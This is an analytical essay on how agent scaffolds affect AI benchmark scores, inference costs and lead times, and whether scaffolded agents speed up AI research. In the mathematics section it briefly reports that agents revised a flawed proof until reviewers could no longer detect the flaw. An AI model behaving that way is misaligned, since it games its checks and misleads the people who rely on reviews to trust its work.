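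The pattern doesn't extend to other strong models. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 4.3 points across the benchmark's four scaffolds, compared with 22.5 for Opus 4.8, and GLM-5.1's hardly varied. The score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which never exceeded 80%, varied by 12 points. All these figures are based on the best of three runs, with partial credit. Without Codex, the scaffold on which both Claude models did worst, the range for Opus 4.8 is 14.5 points.

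### Ceilings and floors

Percentage points can mislead when they describe models of different strength, because no score can exceed 100%. Suppose a scaffold multiplies the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by 1.5. A model that solves 40% of tasks and one that solves 90% then go to

$$\frac{40}{60} \times 1.5 = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; 50\%, \qquad \frac{90}{10} \times 1.5 = 13.5 \;\Rightarrow\; 93\%.$$

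The gain falls from ten points to three, although the scaffold has the same effect on the odds. The gain is also small near zero, where the same scaffold lifts a model from 5% to only 7%.

Odds are also easier to turn into time. If the logarithm of plain models' odds rises by a steady amount $k$ each month, a scaffold's lead time is

$$\text{lead time} = \frac{\ln(\text{odds multiple})}{k},$$

whatever score the model starts from. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, solved 76.8%. That makes $k$ about 0.12, so an odds multiple of 1.5 is worth a little over three months. OpenHands' advantage over mini-SWE-agent was worth nearly five months with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about two with Claude Sonnet 4. These are rough figures, partly because Opus 4.5 ran with extended reasoning.

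The table gives the odds multiple for a weaker and a stronger model on each benchmark. Each pair of scores is one model's lower and higher result, except in the survey, which combines Opus 4 and 4.5.

| Benchmark and comparison | Weaker model | Odds multiple | Stronger model | Odds multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, full range | GPT-4o, 23.2% → 38.8% | 2.1 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, 73.2% → 77.6% | 1.3 |
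| SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 52.8% → 66.4% | 1.8 | Claude Sonnet 4, 64.9% → 70.4% | 1.3 |
| Long inputs, direct answer to best scaffold | GLM-5.3, 9.5% → 42.5% | 7.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 60% → 68% | 1.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, full range | GPT-5, 33.9% → 49.6% | 1.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.4% → 80.2% | 2.8 |
| Multilingual office tasks, full range | Claude Opus 4.7, 61.2% → 80.0% | 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.8, 69.8% → 92.3% | 5.2 |
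| Terminal-Bench 4, full range | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.2% → 9.5% | 3.2 | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% → 57.1% | 3.1 |

The ceiling doesn't explain the smaller gains on software repair or long inputs, since the odds multiples shrink too. Nor does it explain Hu and colleagues' result with DeepSeek on SWE-bench Pro, because the strongest DeepSeek model solved only 34% of the tasks. Below 50%, a constant odds multiple would have made the gap in percentage points grow as models improved. Ramp's published extremes lie between 43% and 73%, where it matters little whether the gain is measured in points or odds.

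The evidence against shrinkage also holds when gains are measured in odds. The increases on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the office tasks remain, although odds are only a rough guide for the office tasks because those scores include partial credit. Starace's statistical test already used odds and showed that the scaffold's effect differed significantly between models.

Other conclusions do change when the gain is measured in odds. In the Terminal-Bench 4 results of Li and colleagues, scores varied across scaffolds by 6 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 27 for Claude Opus 5. In odds, the two ranges are about equal, though DeepSeek's is the difference between two solved tasks and six. In Liu and Han's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by only 2 points on the easier tasks, but that is about 19 failures against 27, an odds multiple of 1.4. Chance could account for a difference of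 that size, so the test doesn't show whether strong models still gain from a better scaffold.

In an expanded version of *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across seven scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. A ceiling may also contribute to this result, because the averages include partial credit, which a strong model earns in almost any scaffold. GPT Sol had the highest average, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.93 points, which for seven scaffolds usually means a range of about 5. But the share of tasks on which it earned full credit, which matters more to users who need a finished product, varied by 9.1 points.

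### Small and weak models

With very small models, the scaffold can determine whether any work gets done. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran five scaffolds with four models that fit on a home graphics card, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Each of the 18 tasks required one or more files, which a program scored. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, with no sign of failure. The share of such empty runs was 6% with Mingbird, a scaffold they built for small models, and 69% with mini-SWE-agent, which works well with large ones.

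Mingbird had the highest average at every size. Its designers had expected the benefit to come from checks that reject false claims that a task is finished, but turning those checks off made no statistically clear difference at any size. A rule against repeating actions mattered more. Without it, the smallest model's average fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and Huang could not tell whether the gain grows or shrinks with model size, because three flaws in the measurements each distort the trend in a different way. None of the small models could reliably produce the replies that one scaffold required, so scores with that scaffold stayed low and fell further behind as models improved with other scaffolds. Mingbird and goose both reached perfect scores on eight of the 18 tasks, which narrowed the gap between them at the top. The 3.7-billion-parameter model came from a different family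 from the other three and produced a peak in the middle of the size range.

The same small model can also look very sensitive to its scaffold in one test and insensitive in another. In an earlier comparison in *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), Gemma4 e2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, scored 0.82 in the Mingbird scaffold and 0.27 in the best of three others. *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) gave the same model three sets of instructions, from two lines to a strict six-stage procedure, and the model solved 91.7% of the tasks with each.

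Cho put every file the model needed into the prompt, so the model didn't have to explore, remember or decide when to stop, which are the things small models fail at in longer runs. More instructions made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, do worse. It solved 95.8% of the tasks with two lines of instructions and 58.3% with a four-step procedure. All ten failures with the procedure came from breaking the required output format. Each model attempted only 24 tasks, once per set of instructions.

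Some models do worse with a scaffold than without one. In *DAR* (2026), a test of reasoning about rules, scaffolds helped leading models but hurt open ones. On numerical questions, Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% with direct answers to 11% in the scaffold Terminus-KIRA, and Qwen3.5-122B fell from 37% to 20%. The extra steps seem to have turned weak reasoning into longer and more confident wrong answers. In a related scaffold, Qwen3.5-122B used about four times as many tokens as the leading models.

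This looks like the opposite of the result on long inputs, where weaker models gained most. The results may differ because of how well the models did without a scaffold. GLM-5.3 solved fewer than one in ten of the long-input problems on its own, so a scaffold could not lower its score by much, while the Qwen models already answered more than a third of the rule questions. A scaffold's benefit can therefore rise with model strength up to some point and then fall, and that point may differ by task.

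### Model strength or a good match

Comparisons between leading models suggest that strength is often the wrong thing to measure. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.9 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 30.2 points in Pi. Researchers could therefore conclude that the stronger model depends either more or less on its scaffold, according to which of these two scaffolds they used to rank the models.

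Li and colleagues traced some of these differences to particular mismatches between model and scaffold. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and this ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Pi has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks hung on a final command that never finished. Stronger models may make fewer such errors on average, but a new model can also behave in ways that an existing scaffold isn't suited to.

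Liu and Han found signs of the same thing in software repair. How much better or worse OpenCode did than each of the other two scaffolds varied across seven models by more than chance would predict (p = 0.013 and 0.019, uncorrected for multiple tests). In *Harness-Bench*, however, choosing the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks raised the share of full-credit results on other tasks by only 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over using one scaffold for all models.

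The evidence for shrinkage is therefore strongest for software repair, and it may not apply to tasks that models have practised less. To separate the effect of practice from the effect of general ability, researchers would need to test several generations of one company's models in the same scaffolds, on both familiar tasks and tasks too new to have influenced training, and repeat each run. Hu and colleagues came closest to this, but they switched off the models' extended reasoning. A model that reasons at length before acting might do more of the scaffold's work itself, or it might make better use of the scaffold.

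## The largest gains, in puzzles and mathematics, and what they cost

On software repair, replacing one working scaffold with another usually changes the score by less than 5 points. On some puzzles and mathematics problems, researchers have gained between 20 and 37 points by changing the scaffold. Some of these gains came with much higher spending on inference, so the scores alone don't show whether the improvement came from the scaffold's design or the extra spending. Giving the plain model the same budget would answer this. Hardly anyone has run that comparison, but published costs and a few partial tests give some idea of the result.

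### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which consists of small turn-based games played on a grid. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the objective, so it has to try actions, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline, so a score of 60% does not mean the agent finished 60% of the games. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

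In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds on games it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
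|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The two scaffolds differ in what they keep from earlier turns. OpenAI had looked into this in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn, though it could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

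The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. In the Standard harness, Astra partly made up for the lost reasoning by writing very dense notes. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces.

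Extra inference can't explain the gain, because at high effort the Provider Adapter run scored 45 points more than the Standard run and cost less than half as much. In the 167 cases where both scaffolds solved the same game at the same reasoning level, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard scaffold by 34 points. The argument that expensive scaffolds would slow takeoff by limiting the number of copies doesn't apply to a gain like this.

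It is less clear that the gain shows any hidden capability. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, and ChatGPT and Codex also keep that reasoning available. The Standard harness therefore removes something the model has learned to rely on. People using Astra in those products get the better memory by default, so the gap is mostly between test conditions and ordinary use.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score of 62.7% as the comparable one, because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide what to write down. It now publishes both figures, clearly labelled. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that general settings available to all of a company's customers are acceptable, while scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" are not. He was willing to accept that different settings make models harder to compare,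 as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

On the same games with the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different setup. Sol also improved, from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens, when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed the record. OpenAI measured this on the public games, where Sol scores higher anyway, so these figures aren't comparable with the 7.8% or 62.7%.

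Some outside scaffolds have produced even larger jumps. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its scaffold, compared with an official 30.16%. The vendor's own figure is comparable with the official score only if both come from the same games, because results can vary widely between games. In a test with Duke University, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built scaffold scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold's builders had presumably put their own understanding of the first game into it.

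A model can also build such aids itself. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize counts these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or notepad.

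### Many attempts at a grid puzzle

The two earlier ARC benchmarks consist of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used a scaffold around GPT-4o to score 50% on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, as he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He had the model write about 8,000 short programs per puzzle, each a guess at the rule. The scaffold ran the programs on the example pairs and chose among them by how well they reproduced the examples. A version with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43%, according to ARC Prize.

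The method depends on heavy inference, but its design also mattered. Greenblatt reports that careful worked examples, better descriptions of the grids and revisions to some of the programs substantially improved on sampling 8,000 programs alone. The two approaches used nearly the same amount of inference, although the revisions required some extra. On Redwood Research's blog, he says getting to 50% took him about six days.

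ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles and rewards brute-force search less. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Johan Land, 2026) describes a scaffold that makes fewer, much more expensive attempts. It collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. The models produce eight of these from a text version of the puzzle, ten from a picture of it, and eleven by writing a program. If the early answers agree, the scaffold skips the rest.

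The scaffold then calls GPT-5.2 three more times to judge the answers. Each judge reads all the answers and the reasoning behind them, then picks a first choice, worth two points, and a second, worth one. The benchmark allows two guesses, so the scaffold submits the two grids with the most points. A judge may also combine parts of several wrong answers into a new one.

Land, who works independently, submitted the system in December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the official result in February 2026. The table shows that result beside those of other systems on the leaderboard at the time.

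| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's scaffold with three models | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold from the company Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land compares his score with the 54% scored by GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. He calls these the best standalone models, but the Gemini result came from Poetiq's scaffold. GPT-5.2 at extra high effort is the more useful baseline, because it produced most of the answers and did all the judging. Land scored 20 points higher than that baseline, at about 20 times the cost.

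The official cost is probably too high. On the public puzzles, Land's own run scored 76.1% for $19.69 per puzzle, about ten times the cost of GPT-5.2 alone. OpenAI's service was unstable during the official run, and Land thinks repeated calls raised the cost. The official run also used a privacy mode in which the models could not run their code while writing it.

For $38.99 per puzzle, GPT-5.2 alone could have made about 20 attempts. Longer reasoning alone would probably not have been enough. GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored 1.3 points higher. Gemini 3 Deep Think cost twice as much as Land's system but scored 28 points lower. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as a model reasons for longer.

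Repeated attempts with a simple vote look much better. The 120 public puzzles contain 167 grids to fill in, and Land's system got 128 right. Submitting the two most common answers for each grid from the same candidates would have got 120 right, or 72%. The judges' choices added seven grids and one combined answer added another, which raised the score by about 5 percentage points for 13% of the total cost. If the official run worked the same way, about 15 of the 20 points gained came from having many varied attempts, and 5 from judging them well.

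Nobody knows how much of those 15 points required different types of attempt rather than just more attempts. Land did not test 29 attempts by GPT-5.2 on the text version alone, because a full run cost about $2,400. Of the 130 grids for which all 29 attempts exist, 15 were solved by only one of the three types of attempt. Some of that is luck, since a few more text attempts might have solved a grid that only the code attempts got right. But for one puzzle, seven of the ten attempts from a picture were correct, compared with one of eight from text and none of eleven from code, so more text or code attempts would have been a poor use of money there.

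The judges were most useful when the attempts agreed on a mistake. In one case, 12 attempts gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another, and only one was right. The attempts agreed on the main rule and differed only at the edge of the grid, so the judges used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. They still missed many correct answers. At least one attempt was right for 144 of the 167 grids, so a perfect verifier would have raised the score to 86%.

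Land also found that detailed instructions made the models worse at the hardest puzzles. When he told them to identify the objects first, or to look for symmetry, their answers became more alike. He ended up with a short prompt that contained little more than the puzzle and a request to explain the reasoning.

### A team of agents for research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark from Epoch AI, originally had 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. Epoch AI kept 48 of them private. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved 23 of the 48 (48%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the system is based on, had solved nine (19%).

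The system is mainly meant to help mathematicians with open problems. One agent agrees on the question with the user and divides the work into parallel projects. Other agents then search the literature, write code and try to prove results, while reviewers look for errors. For the benchmark, the developers removed the conversation with the user and limited the system to 48 hours per problem. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

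The comparison with 19% is unequal because the co-mathematician worked under fewer limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the standard test, in which a model may use at most a million tokens of input and output combined. It can run Python code, but each run must finish within 30 seconds, and nothing defined in one run carries over to the next. The co-mathematician had no token limit and could keep files, run large computations on many machines and look up papers. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, which itself uses much more inference than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Daniel Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the co-mathematician's inference cost was probably higher than that of earlier systems, but they give no cost per problem.

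Nobody has run Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same budget, but other models' results give a rough idea of what more attempts could achieve. The co-mathematician solved 23 problems, including three that no earlier system had solved, and failed on two that at least one earlier system had solved. The earlier systems together had therefore solved 22. Many runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably not have solved as many problems as all the leading models combined, even with a perfect verifier to choose the right answers.

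That comparison doesn't show whether the new tools or the larger token budget mattered more, though both probably helped. On a separate set of 100 research problems, the co-mathematician also did better than a single call to Gemini Deep Think, and the developers examined why. In a problem about geometric tilings, it turned the question into a large logic puzzle and solved it with existing software, while the two models on their own attempted a much harder theoretical proof. In another, it looked up the exact statement of a theorem that the models had only half remembered. More thinking would not easily replace the software or the lookup. In a third problem, reviewers found errors like those the other models had made, and the agents corrected them. A model on its own might manage that with enough extra inference.

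The gain also looks smaller next to the best model from another company. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which did not have Google's scaffold. The co-mathematician solved only five more problems, so luck could account for some of the difference. The scaffold took Google from well behind the leading model to somewhat ahead of it.

Scientific American describes a similar design from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, built around a ChatGPT model that can consult a "council" of other companies' models when it gets stuck. It scored six or seven out of ten, the best of the systems compared, and the cost was again significant.

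### How long the lead lasts

These benchmarks are among the few with the dates needed to calculate a lead time, the number of months until a later model gets the same score without the scaffold.

| Scaffolded result | Later result | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's scaffold, 50% on ARC-AGI-1, June 2024 | OpenAI's o3, 87.5%, December 2024 | 6 months |
| Land's system, 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | about 2 months |
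| The same | GPT-5.6 Sol, 92.5%, July 2026 | at most 7 months |
| AI co-mathematician, 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 98%, September 2026 | at most 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | None yet in the Standard harness | at least 1 month |

The two figures for Land's system differ because it is unclear what counts as a model without a scaffold. Gemini 3 Deep Think passed 72.9% within days of ARC Prize's announcement, about two months after Land submitted his system. But Deep Think also spends heavily on inference, and its preview version cost nearly twice as much per puzzle as Land's system. GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairer comparison because its cost per puzzle is negligible, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Seven months is an upper limit, though, since another cheap model may have passed Land's score earlier.

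The odds of success give a better estimate. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% in December and GPT-5.6 Sol 92.5% in July, so the odds rose from 1.12 to 12.3 in seven months. If their logarithm rose steadily, it rose each month by

$$k = \frac{\ln(12.3/1.12)}{7} \approx 0.34.$$

Land's score corresponds to odds of 2.69, so

$$\text{lead time} = \frac{\ln(2.69/1.12)}{0.34} \approx 2.6 \text{ months}.$$

This is close to the lead over Deep Think, but the lead depends heavily on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, where $k$ was about 0.12, the same improvement in odds would have given a lead of about seven months. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were rising so fast that even a large gain gave only a short lead.

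Greenblatt's six-month lead needs a similar qualification, because his 50% was on the public test set, while *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports o3's 87.5% on non-public puzzles. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), the early version of o3 also cost $200 per puzzle to reach 75% and more than $1,000 to reach 88%. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% for about 49 cents. Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think also far outperformed two earlier scaffolded agents, built by Pang and Berman, on ARC-AGI-2.

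The mathematics scores aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's 98% for Astra is on a version of Tier 4 that was corrected after Epoch AI found errors in the original problems. But the gap between 48% and 98% is too large for the corrections to explain, so Astra, a later model, had almost certainly passed the co-mathematician's level by September.

OpenAI's two settings may not have put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5. They roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. If they did the same on the unpublished games, Sol's score would have risen from 7.8% to about 22%, but Opus 5 had already scored 30.16% on those games without the settings. Plain models were improving very fast on this benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, written a few months before the Astra results, reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5.

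Most of these leads are shorter than the 6 to 12 months that a LessWrong commenter thought vast spending on inference might gain. The leads may not be typical, because companies compete hard for high scores on well-known benchmarks.

### What these tasks have in common

In all three areas, an agent can test part of an idea with little effort and soon learn whether it was wrong. An ARC-AGI-3 game responds immediately to every action, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In the grid puzzles, a program that fails on the examples is certainly wrong. In mathematics, a short calculation can show that a conjecture is false. When a mathematician gave the co-mathematician one of his own conjectures, an early computation showed that it was false in the two smallest cases, and the agents then tried to prove a corrected version.

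ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that accuracy should keep rising with the logarithm of computing power as long as a search has an external verifier. Each doubling of computing power would then add about the same number of points until no problems are left. ARC Prize later called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". Land used refinement to let models debug their own programs, but when he had one call produce hints for the next, the answers became too similar. Refinement seems to work best when something outside the model shows what went wrong.

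None of these checks is complete. A rule can fit every example in an ARC puzzle and still be wrong for the new grid. One of Land's puzzles used a key that translated symbols into colours, and the new grid required using the key in reverse. The first eight attempts all used it the usual way, and because they agreed, the scaffold classed the puzzle as easy and stopped. Stopping early worked on the other 36 grids where the scaffold did so.

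Checking was hardest in the mathematics problems. Epoch AI can grade a final answer by computer, but the co-mathematician did not receive the grade and had to rely on its reviewers. Daniel Zheng and colleagues found that agents sometimes revised a flawed proof until the reviewers could no longer detect the flaw, even though it was still there. In other cases, agents and reviewers disagreed endlessly, and the reasoning got worse with each round. The system still gained 29 points over its base model, so tools and time can help a great deal even when the verifier is unreliable.

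The tasks are also self-contained. Each has a fixed goal and a correct result, and nothing done on one puzzle affects the next, so a scaffold can run many attempts in parallel and discard most of them. An agent changing a company's live database can't discard its failed attempts this way. ARC Prize itself says that the games in ARC-AGI-3 don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

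Benchmarks with automatic scores also make it easier for people to improve a scaffold. Land chose his mix of models and attempts by looking at results on the public puzzles, and his system scored only 3 points lower on the unpublished ones, even without its code tools. What he learned carried over to new puzzles of the same kind, but he has not tested whether it carries over to other kinds of work.

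## Whether scaffolded agents speed up AI research

A scaffold affects takeoff only by speeding up AI research, so a higher score on a puzzle benchmark has no effect by itself. Scaffolding makes more of a model's ability usable, so agents complete more research tasks. If those tasks were holding research up, progress gets faster and the laboratory sooner has better models and scaffolds, which complete more tasks in turn.

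Scaffolded agents can work quickly without speeding up AI research. They may write code faster than people can review it. Experiments need chips, so an agent that designs ten experiments in an hour may wait weeks to run them. Agents may also do a lot of competent work on a question that wasn't worth asking.

### From finished tasks to faster research

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If agents do a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

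$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If agents did 80% of the work instantly, the other 20% would still take as long as before, so a five-month project would take one month. Speeding up the agents' share of the work can therefore make the project at most 1/0.2 = 5 times faster.

| Share of the work agents do | 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
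| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation would speed up software progress eightfold. For a speed-up that large, agents would have to take over at least 87.5% of the work.

The value of a slightly better scaffold depends on how much research agents can already do. If they can do 46% of all research work instantly, a scaffold that raises this to 51% makes research about 10% faster. If they can already do 90%, raising this to 95% doubles its speed. Small gains from scaffolds could therefore have little effect on the speed of research until it is almost fully automated, when they could increase it a great deal.

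That calculation leaves out the time lost to failed attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, and a researcher has to check every result and redo the failures by hand. If checking takes a fraction $c$ of the time needed to do the task by hand, the average time per task is $c + (1-p)$ of that time, so delegation saves time only if $c$ is less than $p$. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, checking has to take less than about 83 minutes. A scaffold that makes results easier to check, for instance by attaching the test output, can speed up research without raising any benchmark score.

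Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes more than 800 fixes that Claude shipped in one month to reduce a type of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says such work wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it didn't save four years of research. The law could also understate the speed-up, if agents plan experiments so well that the same chips produce more results.

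### AlphaEvolve and Google's training software

The clearest case of a scaffold that improved AI development is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. The system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. It gives some of the better ones to a language model (Gemini), which changes them to make new candidates. An evaluator, which the user usually supplies, scores the candidates, and the best go into the next round.

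*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists uses in data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiler-generated code and matrix-multiplication kernels, which are small programs that run constantly on the chips. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

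The difference between 23% and 1% is Amdahl's law at work. A 23% increase in speed shortens the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of the total, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a common estimate, then a 1% saving equals

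$$365 \times \frac{\ln(1/0.99)}{\ln 3} \approx 3.3$$

days of ordinary progress. On Google's scale, the saving is worth a lot of money, and the result shows that the whole chain can work, from a scaffold around Gemini to a cheaper Gemini. It is still far too small to start a takeoff.

AlphaEvolve also needs people to define what counts as a better solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used it for mathematics, found that this was a large part of the job, and that the experts worked over many months to discover the constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. Software for training models is an easier case, since engineers can time a kernel and check that its output is correct.

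### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own work

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. It also found that human review had become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer may ease this bottleneck somewhat. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website.

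In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such self-reports have a poor record. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also objected that the report did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

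Even if staff produce four times as much, AI progress need not be four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if staff work takes up two-thirds of the time and becomes four times as fast, the whole process becomes twice as fast. If staff work takes up less than two-thirds and the rest is spent waiting for experiments and training runs, the overall speed-up is less than twofold. That would fit the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration.

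In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude at least collaborates, but no area reached AL5.

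Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. A model might overrate the work of similar models, although a constant bias would not by itself produce such a steep rise. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26% took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. But people still supervise that 26%, and Claude also speeds up much of the rest.

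OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still helped with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's research organisation recorded 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents' total was still below the staff's. A day of agent effort may achieve much less than a day of a researcher's time.

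The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. This is closer to a measure of research speed, but the researchers had also received more computing power, so agents may account for only part of the increase. Agents also use chips that could run experiments. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents consumed over $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth consumed more than $7,000. A scaffold that runs many agents at once can therefore relieve one bottleneck in research while leaving fewer chips for experiments.

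In newer figures from November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks without human help, counting tasks that take people two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Some researchers' agents cost $23,000 a day. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks for inference. At a 25% success rate, delegating a three-hour programming task saves a researcher time on average only if checking the result takes less than 45 minutes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the 46% as a share of delegated tasks. Researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the share across all tasks of that length could be lower.

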